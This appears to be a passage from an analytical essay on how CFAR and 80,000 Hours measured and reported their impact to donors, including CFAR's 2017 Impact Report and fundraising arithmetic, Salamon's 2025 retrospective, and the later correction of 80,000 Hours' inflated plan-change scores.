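Five months later, Salamon (2016) announced in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* that CFAR had been working on "a simple clear mission" and needed to become understandable to outsiders. One heading is "Brier-boosting, not Signal-boosting". A Brier score measures the accuracy of forecasts, so the heading presumably meant that CFAR would help people judge AI risk accurately instead of just spreading alarm about it.

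The timing fits the idea that CFAR moved towards what its funder valued, but Salamon was already interested in AI. She had worked at MIRI since 2008 and had started CFAR because of AI. The change also cost CFAR some money, because a few readers who gave modest sums said they would stop. One of them feared that staff who worked and socialized with people worried about AI would favour methods of reasoning that led to the same worry.

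Salamon found the new purpose hard to put into words. When Zolayvar (2016) summarized the change in one sentence on Arbital, a discussion site, Salamon replied that CFAR should be about "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk". She added that she hadn't worked out how to say it clearly and would welcome help. Her confusion seems real, and she was writing in a comment thread rather than a fundraising appeal, though her wording could have pleased both kinds of donor. One reader called CFAR's new mission statement "extremely jargon-heavy".

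### The Impact Report of December 2017

In January 2017, CFAR published case studies of alumni whose work was relevant to existential risk (CFAR, 2017). Its *2017 Impact Report*, published that December, was a much more systematic attempt to show what CFAR had achieved. CFAR (2017) traced its founding to a "two-part vision" of training people in rationality and making some of them more likely to work effectively on the world's most important problems. The report covers only the effect alumni had on the world, particularly on AI risk.

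CFAR surveyed its alumni in May 2016 and again, with more open questions, in June 2017. It asked whether they thought their positive impact had increased because of CFAR and, if so, what they were doing differently. Staff then judged whether each person's current path was high-impact, whether it was substantially better than the old one, and whether CFAR had played a significant role in the change. They counted anyone who met all three conditions as having an "increase in expected impact". Planned work could count if the person had taken concrete steps towards it.

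To count, donors usually had to have given at least $5,000 to effective charities, at least $5,000 more than they had given before, and at least $5,000 more than they would have given without CFAR. A plan to give 5 percent of income could also count.

Of 894 alumni, 159 qualified:

| Main kind of impact | People |
|---|---|
| Donations | 32 |
| On a path to technical AI safety, with no job or track record yet | 28 |
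| Other careers in effective altruism | 27 |
| Effective altruism or AI organizations other than MIRI and CFAR | 19 |
| Leading local groups or events | 17 |
| Working or collaborating with MIRI | 15 |
| Working with CFAR or its associated summer programmes | 13 |
| Other | 8 |

The 13 people who had gone to work with CFAR or its summer programmes are doubtful evidence of its impact. Hiring a former student does good only if CFAR's other work does, and the survey was supposed to find out whether that work did good.

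The 159 were 18 percent of all alumni. Roughly half of alumni did not answer, so they were about 35 percent of those who did. Neither percentage is a good estimate of CFAR's success rate. People with good news were probably more likely to reply, which would make the higher figure too high. But about a quarter of respondents failed to qualify only because staff had too little information about them.

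The count also could not measure harm. CFAR recognized that its interviews would tend to miss anyone who would have done high-impact work if CFAR had not steered them elsewhere. The survey had the same problem, because its lowest possible score was zero. One reader of *CFAR 2017 Retrospective* (2017), the companion account of the year's activities, pointed out that CFAR had not listed the unreliability of self-reports among its limitations. This was a fair complaint about the survey, because most of the evidence was what alumni wrote about themselves.

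CFAR's interviews were more careful. In July 2017 it approached 29 of its highest-impact alumni. Two didn't reply or didn't want a profile, and CFAR dropped five more because it did not seem to have affected their paths much, which left 22. Interviewers asked the alumni what "counterfactual you" would be doing if they had never met CFAR. This was a clever way to deal with politeness, because people tend to say yes when asked whether CFAR helped them, but they also like to think they would be doing something valuable without it.

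Staff then estimated how large a donation each person's employer would accept in place of the person, and what percentage of the credit CFAR deserved. They concluded that for 13 of the 22, the increase in impact was worth at least about as much as a new hire at an effective altruism organization. They kept the profiles private because they contained personal details, so outsiders could not check these judgements.

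The case that CFAR did reprint shows how hard it is to assign credit. MIRI had already discussed hiring Benya Fallenstein full-time, but she could not bring herself to leave her doctoral programme. Soon after a workshop in July 2013, she talked it over with a CFAR staff member, realized that the drawbacks could be fixed, and made plans to join MIRI. CFAR gained MIRI a year of her work if she would otherwise have joined a year later, or all of her work there if she would never have joined. Her testimony can't establish which is true. 80,000 Hours had similar trouble with its plan changes.

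All 12 of the profiled alumni who worked directly on AI safety knew about the subject before they came to CFAR, and for eight it was already a major focus. CFAR had also recognized most of the 22 as especially promising when they arrived. So it probably affected AI safety mainly by moving people who were already close to the field.

### How 3.3 became 275 percent

CFAR also rated each person's increase in impact on a scale from 0.1 to 10, which it took from 80,000 Hours. It then compared its special programmes on AI with its ordinary "mainline" workshops. The special programmes had 3.7 times as much impact per participant when CFAR gave every programme full credit for everyone who attended, and 2.9 times as much when it gave all the credit to the first programme a person attended. CFAR averaged the two and got 3.3.

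The number needed careful handling. The special programmes admitted people who were already likely to work on AI, and staff who believed that AI was the most important problem were rating the results. But in its 2017 appeal, published on the same day, CFAR (2017) made the number the basis of a forecast. Pete Michaud, then the executive director, planned to raise the share of special programmes from 20 to 89 percent. With the impact of an ordinary workshop set at 1, he calculated average impact like this:

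2017: 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 3.3 = 1.46

2018: 0.11 × 1 + 0.89 × 3.3 ≈ 3.02

The second figure is 2.07 times the first. Michaud also expected a third more participants, thanks to a permanent venue, which brought the expected total to 2.75 times the impact of 2017. He told donors this was a 275 percent increase, but it is a 175 percent increase.

The larger problem is which programmes Michaud counted as special. CFAR had measured the 3.3 on three kinds of AI programme, but only eight of the 27 events in the new plan clearly fit those kinds. Nine were advanced workshops for alumni, which he justified by saying that attendance "strongly predicts more impact", although CFAR had warned in the Impact Report that its predictors might not be causes. In a footnote, he admitted grouping proven and unproven programmes together and guessed that the unproven ones would do nearly as well. In another, he suggested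 that readers who expected the later programmes to attract weaker candidates might multiply his estimates by 0.8.

Michaud ended by telling donors that raising 28 percent more than last year would produce 45 percent more impact than raising the same amount again. Both percentages are inconsistent with his own figures. Matching the previous fundraiser would have left CFAR about $340,000 short of its $740,000 target, so that fundraiser must have raised about $400,000, and the target was 85 percent higher. He expected the smaller programme to have 55 percent of the full programme's impact, so the full programme would have 82 percent more. Two of his three mistakes flattered CFAR and the third did the opposite, so he was probably careless rather than dishonest.

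The retrospective is much more modest than Michaud's appeal, which counted that year's AI summer programme among those already proven to have a higher impact. The retrospective says it is "a bit early to say" what effect the programme had. In the comments, however, Salamon called CFAR "among the best places to donate" to reduce existential risk. She argued that the good CFAR did rose almost in proportion to the number of free programmes it ran, and that this number rose almost in proportion to donations.

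One commenter thought it strange to cut ordinary workshops when people would pay about $4,000 to attend. Another answered that depending on fees would push CFAR towards rich clients, as happens in the self-help industry. Both fees and donations can distort what an organization does, so CFAR could not have avoided the problem just by replacing one with the other.

Donors gave $759,829, slightly more than the target. One donor explained in *The Story CFAR* that he gave partly because CFAR had benefited him personally, and he told readers to decide whether teaching rationality was worthy "either in the name of AI safety or for its own sake". Michaud had told donors that CFAR hoped for an institutional grant of at least $400,000. The next month Open Philanthropy gave CFAR $1 million over two years. If that was the grant he meant, CFAR had published its Impact Report while a large funder was deciding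 whether to support it.

### The 2019 progress report

CFAR did not run a fundraiser in 2018, after a controversy over how it had handled allegations against a member of its community. By December 2019 it was describing its purpose more narrowly. CFAR (2019) thought its name misled people into believing it wanted to make the whole population more rational, when it wanted "to propagate a particular set of epistemic norms among a particular set of people". About half of its workshop output over the previous two years had gone into recruiting and training people for technical AI safety.

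Much of this was a series of workshops for programmers that CFAR ran with MIRI. Twelve graduates had taken jobs or internships in technical safety research, and CFAR thought the workshops had helped cause nine of these moves. MIRI had hired six graduates. In the same month, MIRI told its own donors that it had added eight research staff in two years. Even if some of the six were not research staff, anyone who wanted MIRI to grow had a good reason to fund CFAR.

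CFAR also counted 66 technical researchers at MIRI, CHAI and three other safety teams and institutes, of whom 38 had attended some kind of workshop. It claimed a causal role in at least 15 careers. The figure of 15 is the useful one, because many of the 38 might have chosen the field before attending a workshop. CFAR guessed that about half of its impact came from other effects, such as better reasoning and new friendships, for which it had less evidence.

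CFAR called itself "one of the best available bets" for using money to reduce existential risk, especially for donors who wanted MIRI's research to grow. It also told anyone who thought little of MIRI's work to lower their estimate of CFAR accordingly. That advice mattered more a year later, when MIRI announced that its largest research project had mostly failed.

CFAR was candid about other weaknesses in the report. It said it had been "really quite bad" at explaining its goals, even to its own staff, and had limited ability to track the effects of its workshops. Of 13 long-term employees who had left, five largely blamed burnout. But CFAR didn't return to the forecast for 2018. It did report that workshop-days had stayed about the same for three years, so the promised growth probably hadn't happened, although workshop-days are not quite the same as participants.

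In the question session that month, Salamon tried describing CFAR's purpose another way, as helping people keep their common sense while taking the prospect of superintelligent AI seriously. She said effective altruists often asked why CFAR still ran ordinary workshops. She answered that without them CFAR would be like a table with too few legs, because staff needed to test their methods on all sorts of people. CFAR was therefore resisting pressure from its supporters to specialize even further.

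The fundraiser brought in $225,552, above its basic target of $200,000 but far below its stretch goal of $650,000. Two months later, Open Philanthropy made its exit grant, and the pandemic then stopped the workshops.

### What Salamon said in December 2025

CFAR was quiet for most of the next five years. Its website has entries for four workshops in the Czech Republic in 2022 and a small one in June 2025, but Kingsley (2025) states in *June 2025 Experimental Mini-Workshop* that he wrote them in September 2025 and backdated them to fill in the history. In late December 2025, CFAR (2025) published a series of posts about how its views had changed. The main post was also an appeal for donations.

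In CFAR's appeal, Salamon wrote that a large majority of donations in 2012–2020 came from people worried about AI. They gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI, or because they thought it would reduce AI risk in some other way. A good part of the workshop income came from effective altruists who had heard that CFAR would make them better at doing good, and so objected less to the $3,900 fee.

Salamon also wrote that she used to feel she had to claim CFAR worked in the "best, most EA-efficient, or most rational way". When someone publicly suggested an improvement, she thought she had to adopt it, refute it, or keep people from making such suggestions again, for example by "withholding information about our workings so folks can't critique our plans".

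She said she kept information back because changing plans and arguing were both burdensome, and because staff lost morale when even a few people said CFAR was doing things wrong. She did not say she did it to please donors. She wrote that between 2014 and 2020, serious public doubts about CFAR made her "freak out". Donors may have added to the pressure, since someone who has called her organization one of the best places to give can't easily welcome a better idea from a stranger. But concern about staff morale could arise even in an organization with no donors.

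Her account of the workshops is the least flattering part. She had mostly judged which participants deserved attention by whether they might do good work on AI safety, give money to CFAR or effective altruism, organize alumni, or spread the culture. She wrote that she had been too tired and frightened about AI to take much interest in people with other skills.

Salamon still credits the old workshops with leading people to work at MIRI and help found other organizations, and she did not withdraw the count of 159 or any other figure from 2017. But she no longer accepts that producing such results justified the way CFAR treated people. She feared that repeating the old approach would do more harm than good on average, once opportunity costs were included. The Impact Report can't show whether she was right, because CFAR had designed it to find benefits.

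Salamon has also reversed CFAR's position on one of its methods. In late 2017 CFAR told alumni that "a surprising amount" of its impact had come from helping participants use Internal Double Crux on existential risk. In this exercise, people stage a dialogue between conflicting parts of themselves. Salamon wrote in the comments on her 2025 post that she doesn't like the technique. She also thought some of the ways staff had used CFAR's methods on one another were unwholesome.

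CFAR has also changed the kind of workshop it holds. In 2017 it wanted only two of its 27 events to be mainline workshops, because mainline workshops seemed to have much less impact. For 2026 it planned about four mainline workshops and listed no special programmes on AI.

### The new appeal

Salamon wrote that CFAR no longer asked anyone to give, attend or work there because it would help with AI risk. She was wary of donations from people looking for a proven way to turn money into lives saved. She hoped for donors who had benefited from CFAR, felt at home there, or wanted to see the experiment tried. If CFAR couldn't support itself this way, she would close it rather than appeal to AI risk again.

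CFAR had about $129,000, enough for four months. It set a basic target of $125,000 and a higher one of $200,000. It expected these costs for 2026, after fees and rents:

| Item | Net cost |
|---|---|
| Administration | $72,000 |
| Venue, after $200,000 in outside bookings | $85,000 |
| Four workshops | $130,600 |
| Developing new classes | $25,000 |
| Total | $312,600 |

CFAR gave a lower figure for the venue's cost, $20,000 to $50,000, which subtracts what it would save by holding its own events there. But its estimate for the workshops seems to include that saving already. Subtracting the $129,000 from the total leaves about $184,000, so the $200,000 that CFAR said it needed to reach the end of 2026 comfortably is reasonable. Salamon also told readers, as few appeals do, that the organization would probably continue even if nobody gave, because it could sell the venue to pay for a few years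 of work.

She also wrote that Duncan Sabien, a former curriculum director, had spoken strongly against CFAR, and that several old friends and colleagues had quietly doubted that restarting it was a good idea. Most people she heard from were enthusiastic. She announced in the appeal that CFAR might bring back a co-founder it had publicly barred from staff roles, reasoning that readers who objected could decline to donate.

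Donors who gave at least $5,000 could have lunch with the staff, who would then discuss "the coolest parts of you" in a post on LessWrong. Alternatively, CFAR would write about a book the donor loved. In the same appeal, Salamon regretted having once judged how cool people were partly by whether they were likely to donate. A large gift could still buy public attention from CFAR, even though it had just criticized itself for giving donors too much attention.

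Salamon later confirmed on CFAR's page on Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, that the appeal had fallen short of its goal, but she did not give the total there. CFAR had planned four workshops a year, but it had held one in January 2026 and scheduled the next for September.

The same page lists the large gifts CFAR received in 2025, $150,000 from SFF and $166,000 from a private donor. They total more than one and a half times the higher target. CFAR no longer promises a benefit for AI safety, but it still gets much of its money from SFF, which mostly supports work on AI, and it expected more from SFF that winter.

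### Checking Salamon's account

Salamon was describing events from five to thirteen years earlier in a post that asked for money, and she had reason to draw a sharp contrast between the old CFAR and the new one. But documents from the time support several of her points. CFAR claimed to be among the best uses of a donor's money in 2017 and again in 2019. Most of the qualities she remembers valuing in participants also appear in the Impact Report, which credited people for working on AI safety, donating and leading local groups.

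Her claim about donors also fits the known grants, though not perfectly. By June 2022 CFAR had received over $3.5 million from Open Philanthropy and over $1.6 million from SFF, according to EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality*. But Open Philanthropy had given about a third of its money, $1.2 million, to summer programmes for students, a very indirect way to find staff for MIRI. Without a full list of donors and their reasons, nobody outside CFAR can confirm that a large majority gave because of AI.

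Salamon's claim about withholding information is the hardest to check, because she gave no example of something she had withheld. In 2019 CFAR was becoming more open. It planned to publicly release its workshop handbook and to set up an outside board that would publish progress reports. This doesn't refute her claim, since an organization can publish its teaching materials and still hide its plans.

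Leah, who taught at CFAR for a year in its early period, partly agrees with Salamon. She commented that some colleagues clearly saw the job as their best way to reduce existential risk. She did not, so that goal had much less influence on how she viewed recruitment and results. She told people that she taught "defensive driving for your brain". Her comment suggests that the motives Salamon describes did not shape everyone's teaching.

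Salamon's appeal said that the instructor Jack Carroll liked the participants at the November 2025 workshop "for the first time instead of feeling at war". Carroll also corrected the appeal in the comments, writing that "at war" was an exaggeration and that they had always liked participants in many ways. In the past, though, Carroll had felt pressure to represent CFAR and its skills, and had hidden from people between classes. Another reader pointed out that event organizers often find attendees exhausting. That could explain some of the strain without any influence from donors or AI.

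Sabien's criticism goes further than Salamon's. He posted it under CFAR's earlier announcement that the workshops were returning, not in reply to her December account. He wrote that some staff had agendas, often unstated, that could come before participants' interests, though for more than 95 percent of participants this did not seem to have been a problem. He strongly discouraged his own friends and family from attending.

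Sabien agreed with Salamon that CFAR sometimes valued people for their usefulness. But he had no confidence that the organization had changed, and said he would give little weight to assurances from the people responsible. He declined to give details, and another commenter objected that nobody could answer such a general charge. Two other former instructors publicly welcomed the new workshops.

The main evidence of reform is Salamon's report of the November workshop, where participants rated a long session of working in pairs above every other activity. She was relieved that the staff felt relaxed and enjoyed reading the exit surveys. The surveys are encouraging, but most participants seem to have been satisfied with the old workshops too. Sabien was worried about a small minority, and a survey of about 25 people could easily include one or none of them.

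Salamon's candour could also attract money. LessWrong's readers tend to admire people who admit mistakes, and one reason she suggested for donating was to get a clearer view of what had happened to the hopes of the original rationality movement. At least one commenter donated, and another found much of the post "viscerally relaxing". But she had voiced concerns about her own and CFAR's past work before this appeal. She also told potential donors about a critic who thought people should stay away, which suggests that raising money wasn't her only aim. The appeal missed its goal, though a more conventional one might have done worse.

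## How 80,000 Hours measured its impact

CFAR rated its alumni on a scale borrowed from 80,000 Hours, which used it to set targets, report its growth and ask for money. An analyst at 80,000 Hours' largest donor then followed up some of its best cases and estimated that it had overstated its impact by a factor of two.

### Plan changes and their weights

A visit to the 80,000 Hours website does little good unless the reader then does something different, so 80,000 Hours counts plan changes. Under 80,000 Hours' *New definition of a significant plan change*, a change counted when someone told the staff that 80,000 Hours had caused them to change their intended career path, and thought they would do more good as a result. Staff then worked out the total like this:

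total impact = number of plan changes × value of the average plan change

80,000 Hours updated the number of plan changes every month, but their average value only once every year or two. It left the hardest questions to the less frequent evaluation: whether the new plan was really better, and whether another group would have caused it anyway. This saved a small team a lot of time, but it meant the monthly figure depended on what people said about themselves.

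For 80,000 Hours' *We've caused 188 significant plan changes* (2015), staff surveyed readers on whether 80,000 Hours had "caused you to significantly change your career plans", and offered one respondent a $200 prize. Of 218 people, 85 said yes. To answer well, people have to imagine the career they would otherwise have had, and the question doesn't prompt them to do so.

Counting people also gave small plan changes the same weight as large ones. 80,000 Hours (2016) had aimed for 50 plan changes a month by October 2016, and recorded more than 200 that month. Over the year the count rose sixfold, from 245 to 1,465, but more than half of the new changes were tiny, and the number of large ones rose only from 11 to 19. 80,000 Hours had anticipated this problem, and in October 2015 had started to weight each change by its size and expected impact, to make the measure "harder to grow by adding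 lots of small plan changes".

The weighted total is the IASPC score. The weights were 0.1, 1 and 10 until the 2017 review, which added 100 and 1,000.

| Weight | Typical case | Recorded by November 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A slighter version of a change rated 1 | 1,618 |
| 1 | Someone switches graduate programme, or pledges part of their income to charity | 1,498 |
| 10 | A young graduate in a quantitative subject reads about AI safety, gets coaching and starts graduate study in it | 95 |
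| 100 | A doctor finds the website while looking for ways to do more good, gets advice and moves into work on catastrophic biological risks | 11 |
| 1,000 | Only one person, whose story is private | 1 |

These are ratings of expected impact, much of which had not happened yet. In 2017, 80,000 Hours estimated that 40 percent of the people newly rated 10 were already having an impact, compared with 72 percent the year before. It was now sending more people to graduate school to become researchers, which takes years to produce results, so the score relied more on forecasts.

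### Four people and half of the points

80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017) announced that new points had doubled in a year, from roughly 1,200 to 2,400, and that the annual rate had grown 23-fold since 2013. The same passage of the summary mentions ten changes rated 100 and one rated 1,000. A reader who added these to the year's smaller changes would get a different total:

728 × 0.1 + 632 × 1 + 50 × 10 + 10 × 100 + 1 × 1,000 ≈ 3,205

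A table further down shows that the ten are the count for 80,000 Hours' whole history, and that only three of them date from 2017 (two, in the next year's version). When staff raised someone's rating, they added only the difference, so moving a person from 10 to 100 added 90 points. The table with the new categories has four more entries for 2017 than the table without them, which suggests that all four of the year's top changes involved people 80,000 Hours had already counted.

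| Rating | Changes in 2017 | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 728 | 73 |
| 1 | 632 | 632 |
| 10 | 50 | 500 |
| 100 | 3 | 270 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 900 to 990 |
| Total | 1,414 | 2,375 to 2,465 |

This matches the published figure of 2,400. Four people accounted for about half of the year's points, and one of them accounted for nearly 40 percent. Over 80,000 Hours' whole history, which includes more than 3,200 plan changes, the top eleven people account for about 44 percent of the points.

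The 23-fold growth comes from dividing 2,400 by the 102 points of 2013. Without the new categories, growth is 12-fold, a figure that 80,000 Hours gave in the same paragraph. With the new categories but without the person rated 1,000, it is about 14-fold. The starting year also matters, because 2013 had no changes rated 100 and 2015 had four. Measured from 2015, growth is a little under fourfold with the new weights and 4.6-fold without them. The unweighted number of plan changes fell by 4 percent in 2017.

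80,000 Hours also assigned points to the year in which staff learned of a change or revised their opinion of it. It first recorded its top person in 2016 and raised the rating in 2017, so part of the apparent doubling of output came from re-rating someone it had already helped. The EA Newsletter reported the growth more carefully than the review did, writing beside a link to the fundraiser that 80,000 Hours had grown "about 2-fold", depending on the metric.

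It may be reasonable for a few people to dominate the score, since some careers probably achieve hundreds of times more than others and a measure that treated them alike would be worse. But such a score is a poor measure of growth from one year to the next, and its accuracy depends on how well a handful of cases were judged.

### The target it dropped

80,000 Hours tripled its monthly rate of points in 2016 and aimed to triple its total again in 2017. It also decided to concentrate on changes rated 10, which conflicted with the growth target. These changes came on average about two years after the person first engaged with the website, and several projects planned for 2017 were better suited to producing changes rated 1.

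In the middle of the year, 80,000 Hours replaced the target with a new one of 40 changes rated 10, up from 19, and recorded 50. It told readers that it would have missed the original target, and listed "Set an unrealistic IASPC target" among its mistakes. It fell short of tripling its 2016 total under both the old and new weights. Tripling the total would have taken 2,766 points on the old weights, and it reached 1,205. On the new weights, it would have needed about 3,600 and reached 2,400.

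Some of the growth in changes rated 10 came from staff making an extra effort to assess their impact. This was part of the reason the count reached 11 in one month and 13 in another, compared with about seven in an ordinary month late in the year. The extra people were real, but 80,000 Hours counted them earlier than it otherwise would have.

80,000 Hours also cited the points when asking for money. In *Why donate to 80,000 Hours*, it told potential donors that it was tracking an average of 130 points a month, and conceded that its evidence of impact was less robust than some other organizations'.

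### Plan changes in dollars

In the 2017 review, 80,000 Hours also valued plan changes in "donor dollars". A change's value is the extra money that the next best choice of 80,000 Hours' donors would need to do as much good. Staff estimated this for their ten best cases, and for most of them also asked at least two outsiders for estimates.

| Group | Estimated value | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
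| Most valuable person | $20.0M | 36% |
| Next nine people | $15.2M | 27% |
| 90 others rated 10 | $9.0M | 16% |
| 1,500 rated 1 | $10.5M | 19% |
| 1,600 rated 0.1 | $1.1M | 2% |

The total of $55.8 million was 29 times what 80,000 Hours had ever spent, or 9.6 times the cost once staff included the value of other work they could have been doing. 80,000 Hours deserves credit for including this cost, which it said most similar charities leave out. But the estimates were very uncertain. The range for the most valuable person ran from $700,000 to $60 million, and staff thought that a year earlier they would have valued the same person at about $3 million. The average for the 1,500 people rated 1 came from a sample of ten.

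Many of the values drew heavily on a survey that asked roughly 30 leaders in effective altruism what they would pay for extra staff time. A year later, 80,000 Hours wrote that it should have been more sceptical of the survey. For one thing, it had given too little thought to how much senior staff time new recruits take up.

In the review, 80,000 Hours also claimed that its cost-effectiveness ratio had nearly doubled during 2017, from 5.2 to 9.3, and that nearly all of the increase came from the person rated 1,000. But the 5.2 is wrong, because staff used $4,093,747 as the total cost up to the end of 2016. Another table in the review lists that amount as the cost of 2017 alone, and about $1.7 million for all earlier years combined. With the right figure, the ratio at the end of 2016 was 12.5, so it fell during 2017, although donors read that it had risen. Much of the fall comes from a sixfold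 rise in the value 80,000 Hours placed on a year of its staff's time, so it is poor evidence that the advice got worse.

### The review of 2018

80,000 Hours (2019) recorded ten new changes rated 100 in 2018, as many as in its whole earlier history, but missed its target of 2,200 points by 487. It attributed the shortfall mainly to not finding a second person whose change was worth 1,000 points. It calculated that its score had grown 31 percent if the first such person was excluded. It had also lost a team member for more than six months, which left less time for advising.

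In 2018 staff downgraded seven people they had previously rated 10, and for the first time they systematically recorded people whose careers they had made worse. They also found that their standard for a rating of 10 had drifted upwards, so they thought the 38 changes they reported at that rating were about 20 percent too few. The correct number would be about 47, which would add roughly 95 points, or between 5 and 6 percent of the year's total.

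The more serious problem was deciding how much credit 80,000 Hours should get for a career change. It knew that someone might have changed careers without it, or might have made the same change a few years later, and said it adjusted for this. The adjustment could remove 20 percent or less of the value in some cases and 80 percent or more in others. A change that would be worth $1 million with full credit might therefore count as $800,000 or $200,000, depending mostly on a judgement about what the person would have done without 80,000 Hours.

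The review gives several named examples, including Michael Page, a lawyer who became a manager at the Centre for Effective Altruism and then worked on AI policy. He estimated that 80,000 Hours had brought his move forward by two years. 80,000 Hours admitted that it was hard to be confident about any single case, but thought the examples "become convincing" as a group. Combining cases tends to cancel out random errors, but not errors that mostly lean the same way, which are likely when an organization asks people it has helped how much it helped them.

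### Ajeya Cotra's follow-up

Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, contacted some of the people behind the top plan changes in the 2018 review. She asked them in more detail what would have happened without 80,000 Hours. Some of them gave it a significantly smaller role than the review had.

80,000 Hours then reviewed its evaluation system and the points it had already claimed. It decided it had been too optimistic about how easily it could cause a "trajectory change", a long-term change of direction that would not otherwise have happened. This was especially true for people who already had ties to effective altruism, because others in the movement might well have helped them make the same change. Five people it had rated 100 or higher did not meet its new standard. Cotra estimated that the 2018 evaluation had overstated the impact of the tracked changes by a factor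 of two. 80,000 Hours was unsure how large the correction should be, but believed its new standard was similar to hers. On its mistakes page, 80,000 Hours called this the most important mistake it found in 2019.

By the end of 2018, 80,000 Hours had recorded about 20 changes rated 100 and one rated 1,000, worth about 3,000 points together. The mistakes page does not identify the five rejected cases. Removing them would cut the total by about a sixth if all five had been rated 100, or by almost half if they included the change rated 1,000.

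A factor of two also matters more for some of 80,000 Hours' estimates than for others. Halving the benefits in the 2017 donor-dollar figures would still leave them at almost five times the costs. The 2018 review valued a typical change rated 100 at a year or more of work as good as that of 80,000 Hours' own staff, and calculated that each change took 0.45 of a staff year. If the value was one year, halving it would barely cover the staff time, before counting the $45,000 that each change also cost (the review's own totals suggest a figure nearer $53,000). Neither calculation includes the future effects of past work, which 80,000 Hours expected to be large.

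The investigation turned up other faults:

- When 80,000 Hours brought someone's move forward, it had not properly allowed for the skills and connections the person would have gained in the meantime.
- Its estimates of what people would otherwise have achieved were confused, in a way that probably made it look more cost-effective.
- Its case studies were often unclear and sounded more optimistic than the staff intended.
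- Ratings were sometimes inconsistent, because the standards were not clear enough.
- Staff had not investigated the top changes as thoroughly as they should have.
- They had put a lot of work into a score that many donors did not find useful and that often did not help them set priorities either.

The inconsistent ratings could err in either direction, but the other faults in the estimates mostly exaggerated 80,000 Hours' impact. Its need for money could explain that, but there are more innocent explanations. People tend to give generous credit when they thank someone for free advice. Several groups may also have helped the same person. If each group's help was necessary, each can honestly say that the career change would not have happened without it, so adding up their claims would count one change several times.

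### Who could have found the problem sooner?

80,000 Hours had used weighted scores for about four years before it made the correction. Cotra's method was simple, and the staff could have asked the same questions in 2016, since they already knew the people and had written up many of their cases. But they might not have got the same answers, because people find it easier to tell a third party that 80,000 Hours made little difference than to tell the person who gave them the advice.

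Ordinary readers had little chance of finding it, since most of the case studies were private. 80,000 Hours offered more detail to anyone considering a gift of over $100,000. Readers could still question the reasoning. After the 2017 review, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that several of the top changes had put people into competitive jobs at effective altruism organizations, where another good candidate would probably have been hired instead. 80,000 Hours replied that these organizations were short of talent, so an extra staff member could make a big difference even though the employer could have hired someone else. The commenter's objection differed from Cotra's, but both concerned the same weak point, which was how much would have happened anyway. Readers could also have found the wrong cost figure without any private information.

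Large donors were in the best position to check the figures. Five of them supplied 85 percent of the $2.1 million that 80,000 Hours set out to raise in early 2017, and Open Philanthropy gave about half of the money. About half of the $7.5 million that Open Philanthropy recommended in that area of its grantmaking in 2017 went to 80,000 Hours and its parent, the Centre for Effective Altruism. Open Philanthropy also knew the field well enough to reach the people concerned. The doctor who moved into biological risk, for instance, was doing a doctorate that Open Philanthropy paid for. Open Philanthropy first gave 80,000 Hours a grant in 2017 and made the check about two years later. That delay was reasonable for a funder, but it left time for another round of inflated figures.

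The check worked, but it depended on an outside donor with unusual access and the patience to use it. In its 2018 review, 80,000 Hours had mentioned "additional issues" with its estimates that it hoped to fix in 2019, and encouraged donors to make their own assessments. It isn't clear whether Cotra had already contacted anyone by then. Once 80,000 Hours had her results, it published them along with her estimate, although no one outside could have forced it to. However, the 2017 review still gives the uncorrected 23-fold growth figure, under a general note that the page is out of date.

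### Two measures in place of one

In 2019, 80,000 Hours spent about one staff member's full working time on two new systems for measuring its impact. One examines the few career changes that account for most of the expected value, and measures them in discounted impact-adjusted peak years (DIPY). This is an estimate of the extra years of work a change adds at the height of a person's career, adjusted for how much good the work does, with less weight given to later years. Staff now want much stronger evidence before concluding that they changed the direction of someone's life, and a new case study template includes a question about what else influenced the person.

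This deals with the fault that Cotra found, but the person who ran impact evaluation at 80,000 Hours for several years later explained that DIPY figures take hundreds of hours to produce and arrive years late. Two people often rate the same case differently, and one person may rate it differently on another day. 80,000 Hours staff still conduct most of the interviews, so politeness remains a problem, and outsiders still can't read the case studies.

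The second measure, criteria-based plan changes (CBPC), is meant to be quicker, more consistent and easier for donors to understand. Someone counts if they took a different job or graduate course and there was at least a 30 percent chance that they would not have done so without 80,000 Hours. In the 2022 user survey, 1,021 people said 80,000 Hours had increased their impact, and 266 of them met this standard. Staff found 19 of those cases especially impressive and another 69 moderately so.

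The stricter question cut the count from 1,021 to 266. But 30 percent is still a low threshold, because it allows a 70 percent chance that the person would have made the change anyway. If all 266 people were exactly at the threshold, 80,000 Hours would have caused about 80 of the changes. The estimate would be higher if many were well above it, but it would still depend on people's guesses about what they would have done otherwise.

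By the review of 2021 and 2022, 80,000 Hours had stopped relying on one main score. It used surveys, usage data, impressions of its work, and case studies it had last analysed in 2020. One reader asked it to give more prominence to actual changes in people's behaviour. The former head of impact evaluation replied that they had never managed to create a measure strong enough to rely on the way a company relies on revenue.

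### Hours, clicks and placements

In early 2025, 80,000 Hours narrowed its focus to helping the world get safely through the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Its review of 2023 to mid-2025 consists mostly of counts for each programme and gives no totals for DIPY or CBPC (80,000 Hours, 2025).

| | 2022 | 2024 | Change |
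|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $6.66M | $10.38M | +56% |
| Staff and contractors (full-time equivalent) | 24.1 | 36.8 | +53% |
| Hours people spent on its content | 445,955 | 578,733 | +30% |
| Advising calls | 1,423 | 1,317 | −7% |
| Clicks on job advertisements | 431,602 | 961,519 | +123% |

These figures are much harder to inflate by wishful thinking than a rating of 1,000, and they are available on time. But they measure attention and activity, and an hour spent watching a video may or may not change a career. 80,000 Hours suspected that its growing YouTube audience was less engaged than its others. By the time it wrote the review, it had already recorded more than twice as many hours in 2025 as in all of 2024, mostly because of its videos, and most of the people watching would have scored zero on the old scale.

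The change is clearest in advising. In the 2018 review, 80,000 Hours forecast that one more adviser working for a year would eventually produce between 300 and 3,000 points, with a best guess of 1,000. The later review gives the number of calls and an average usefulness rating, which stayed close to 6 out of 7 from 2020 to 2024. It gives no results per adviser. Someone can rate a call as very useful and still carry on with the plan they already had.

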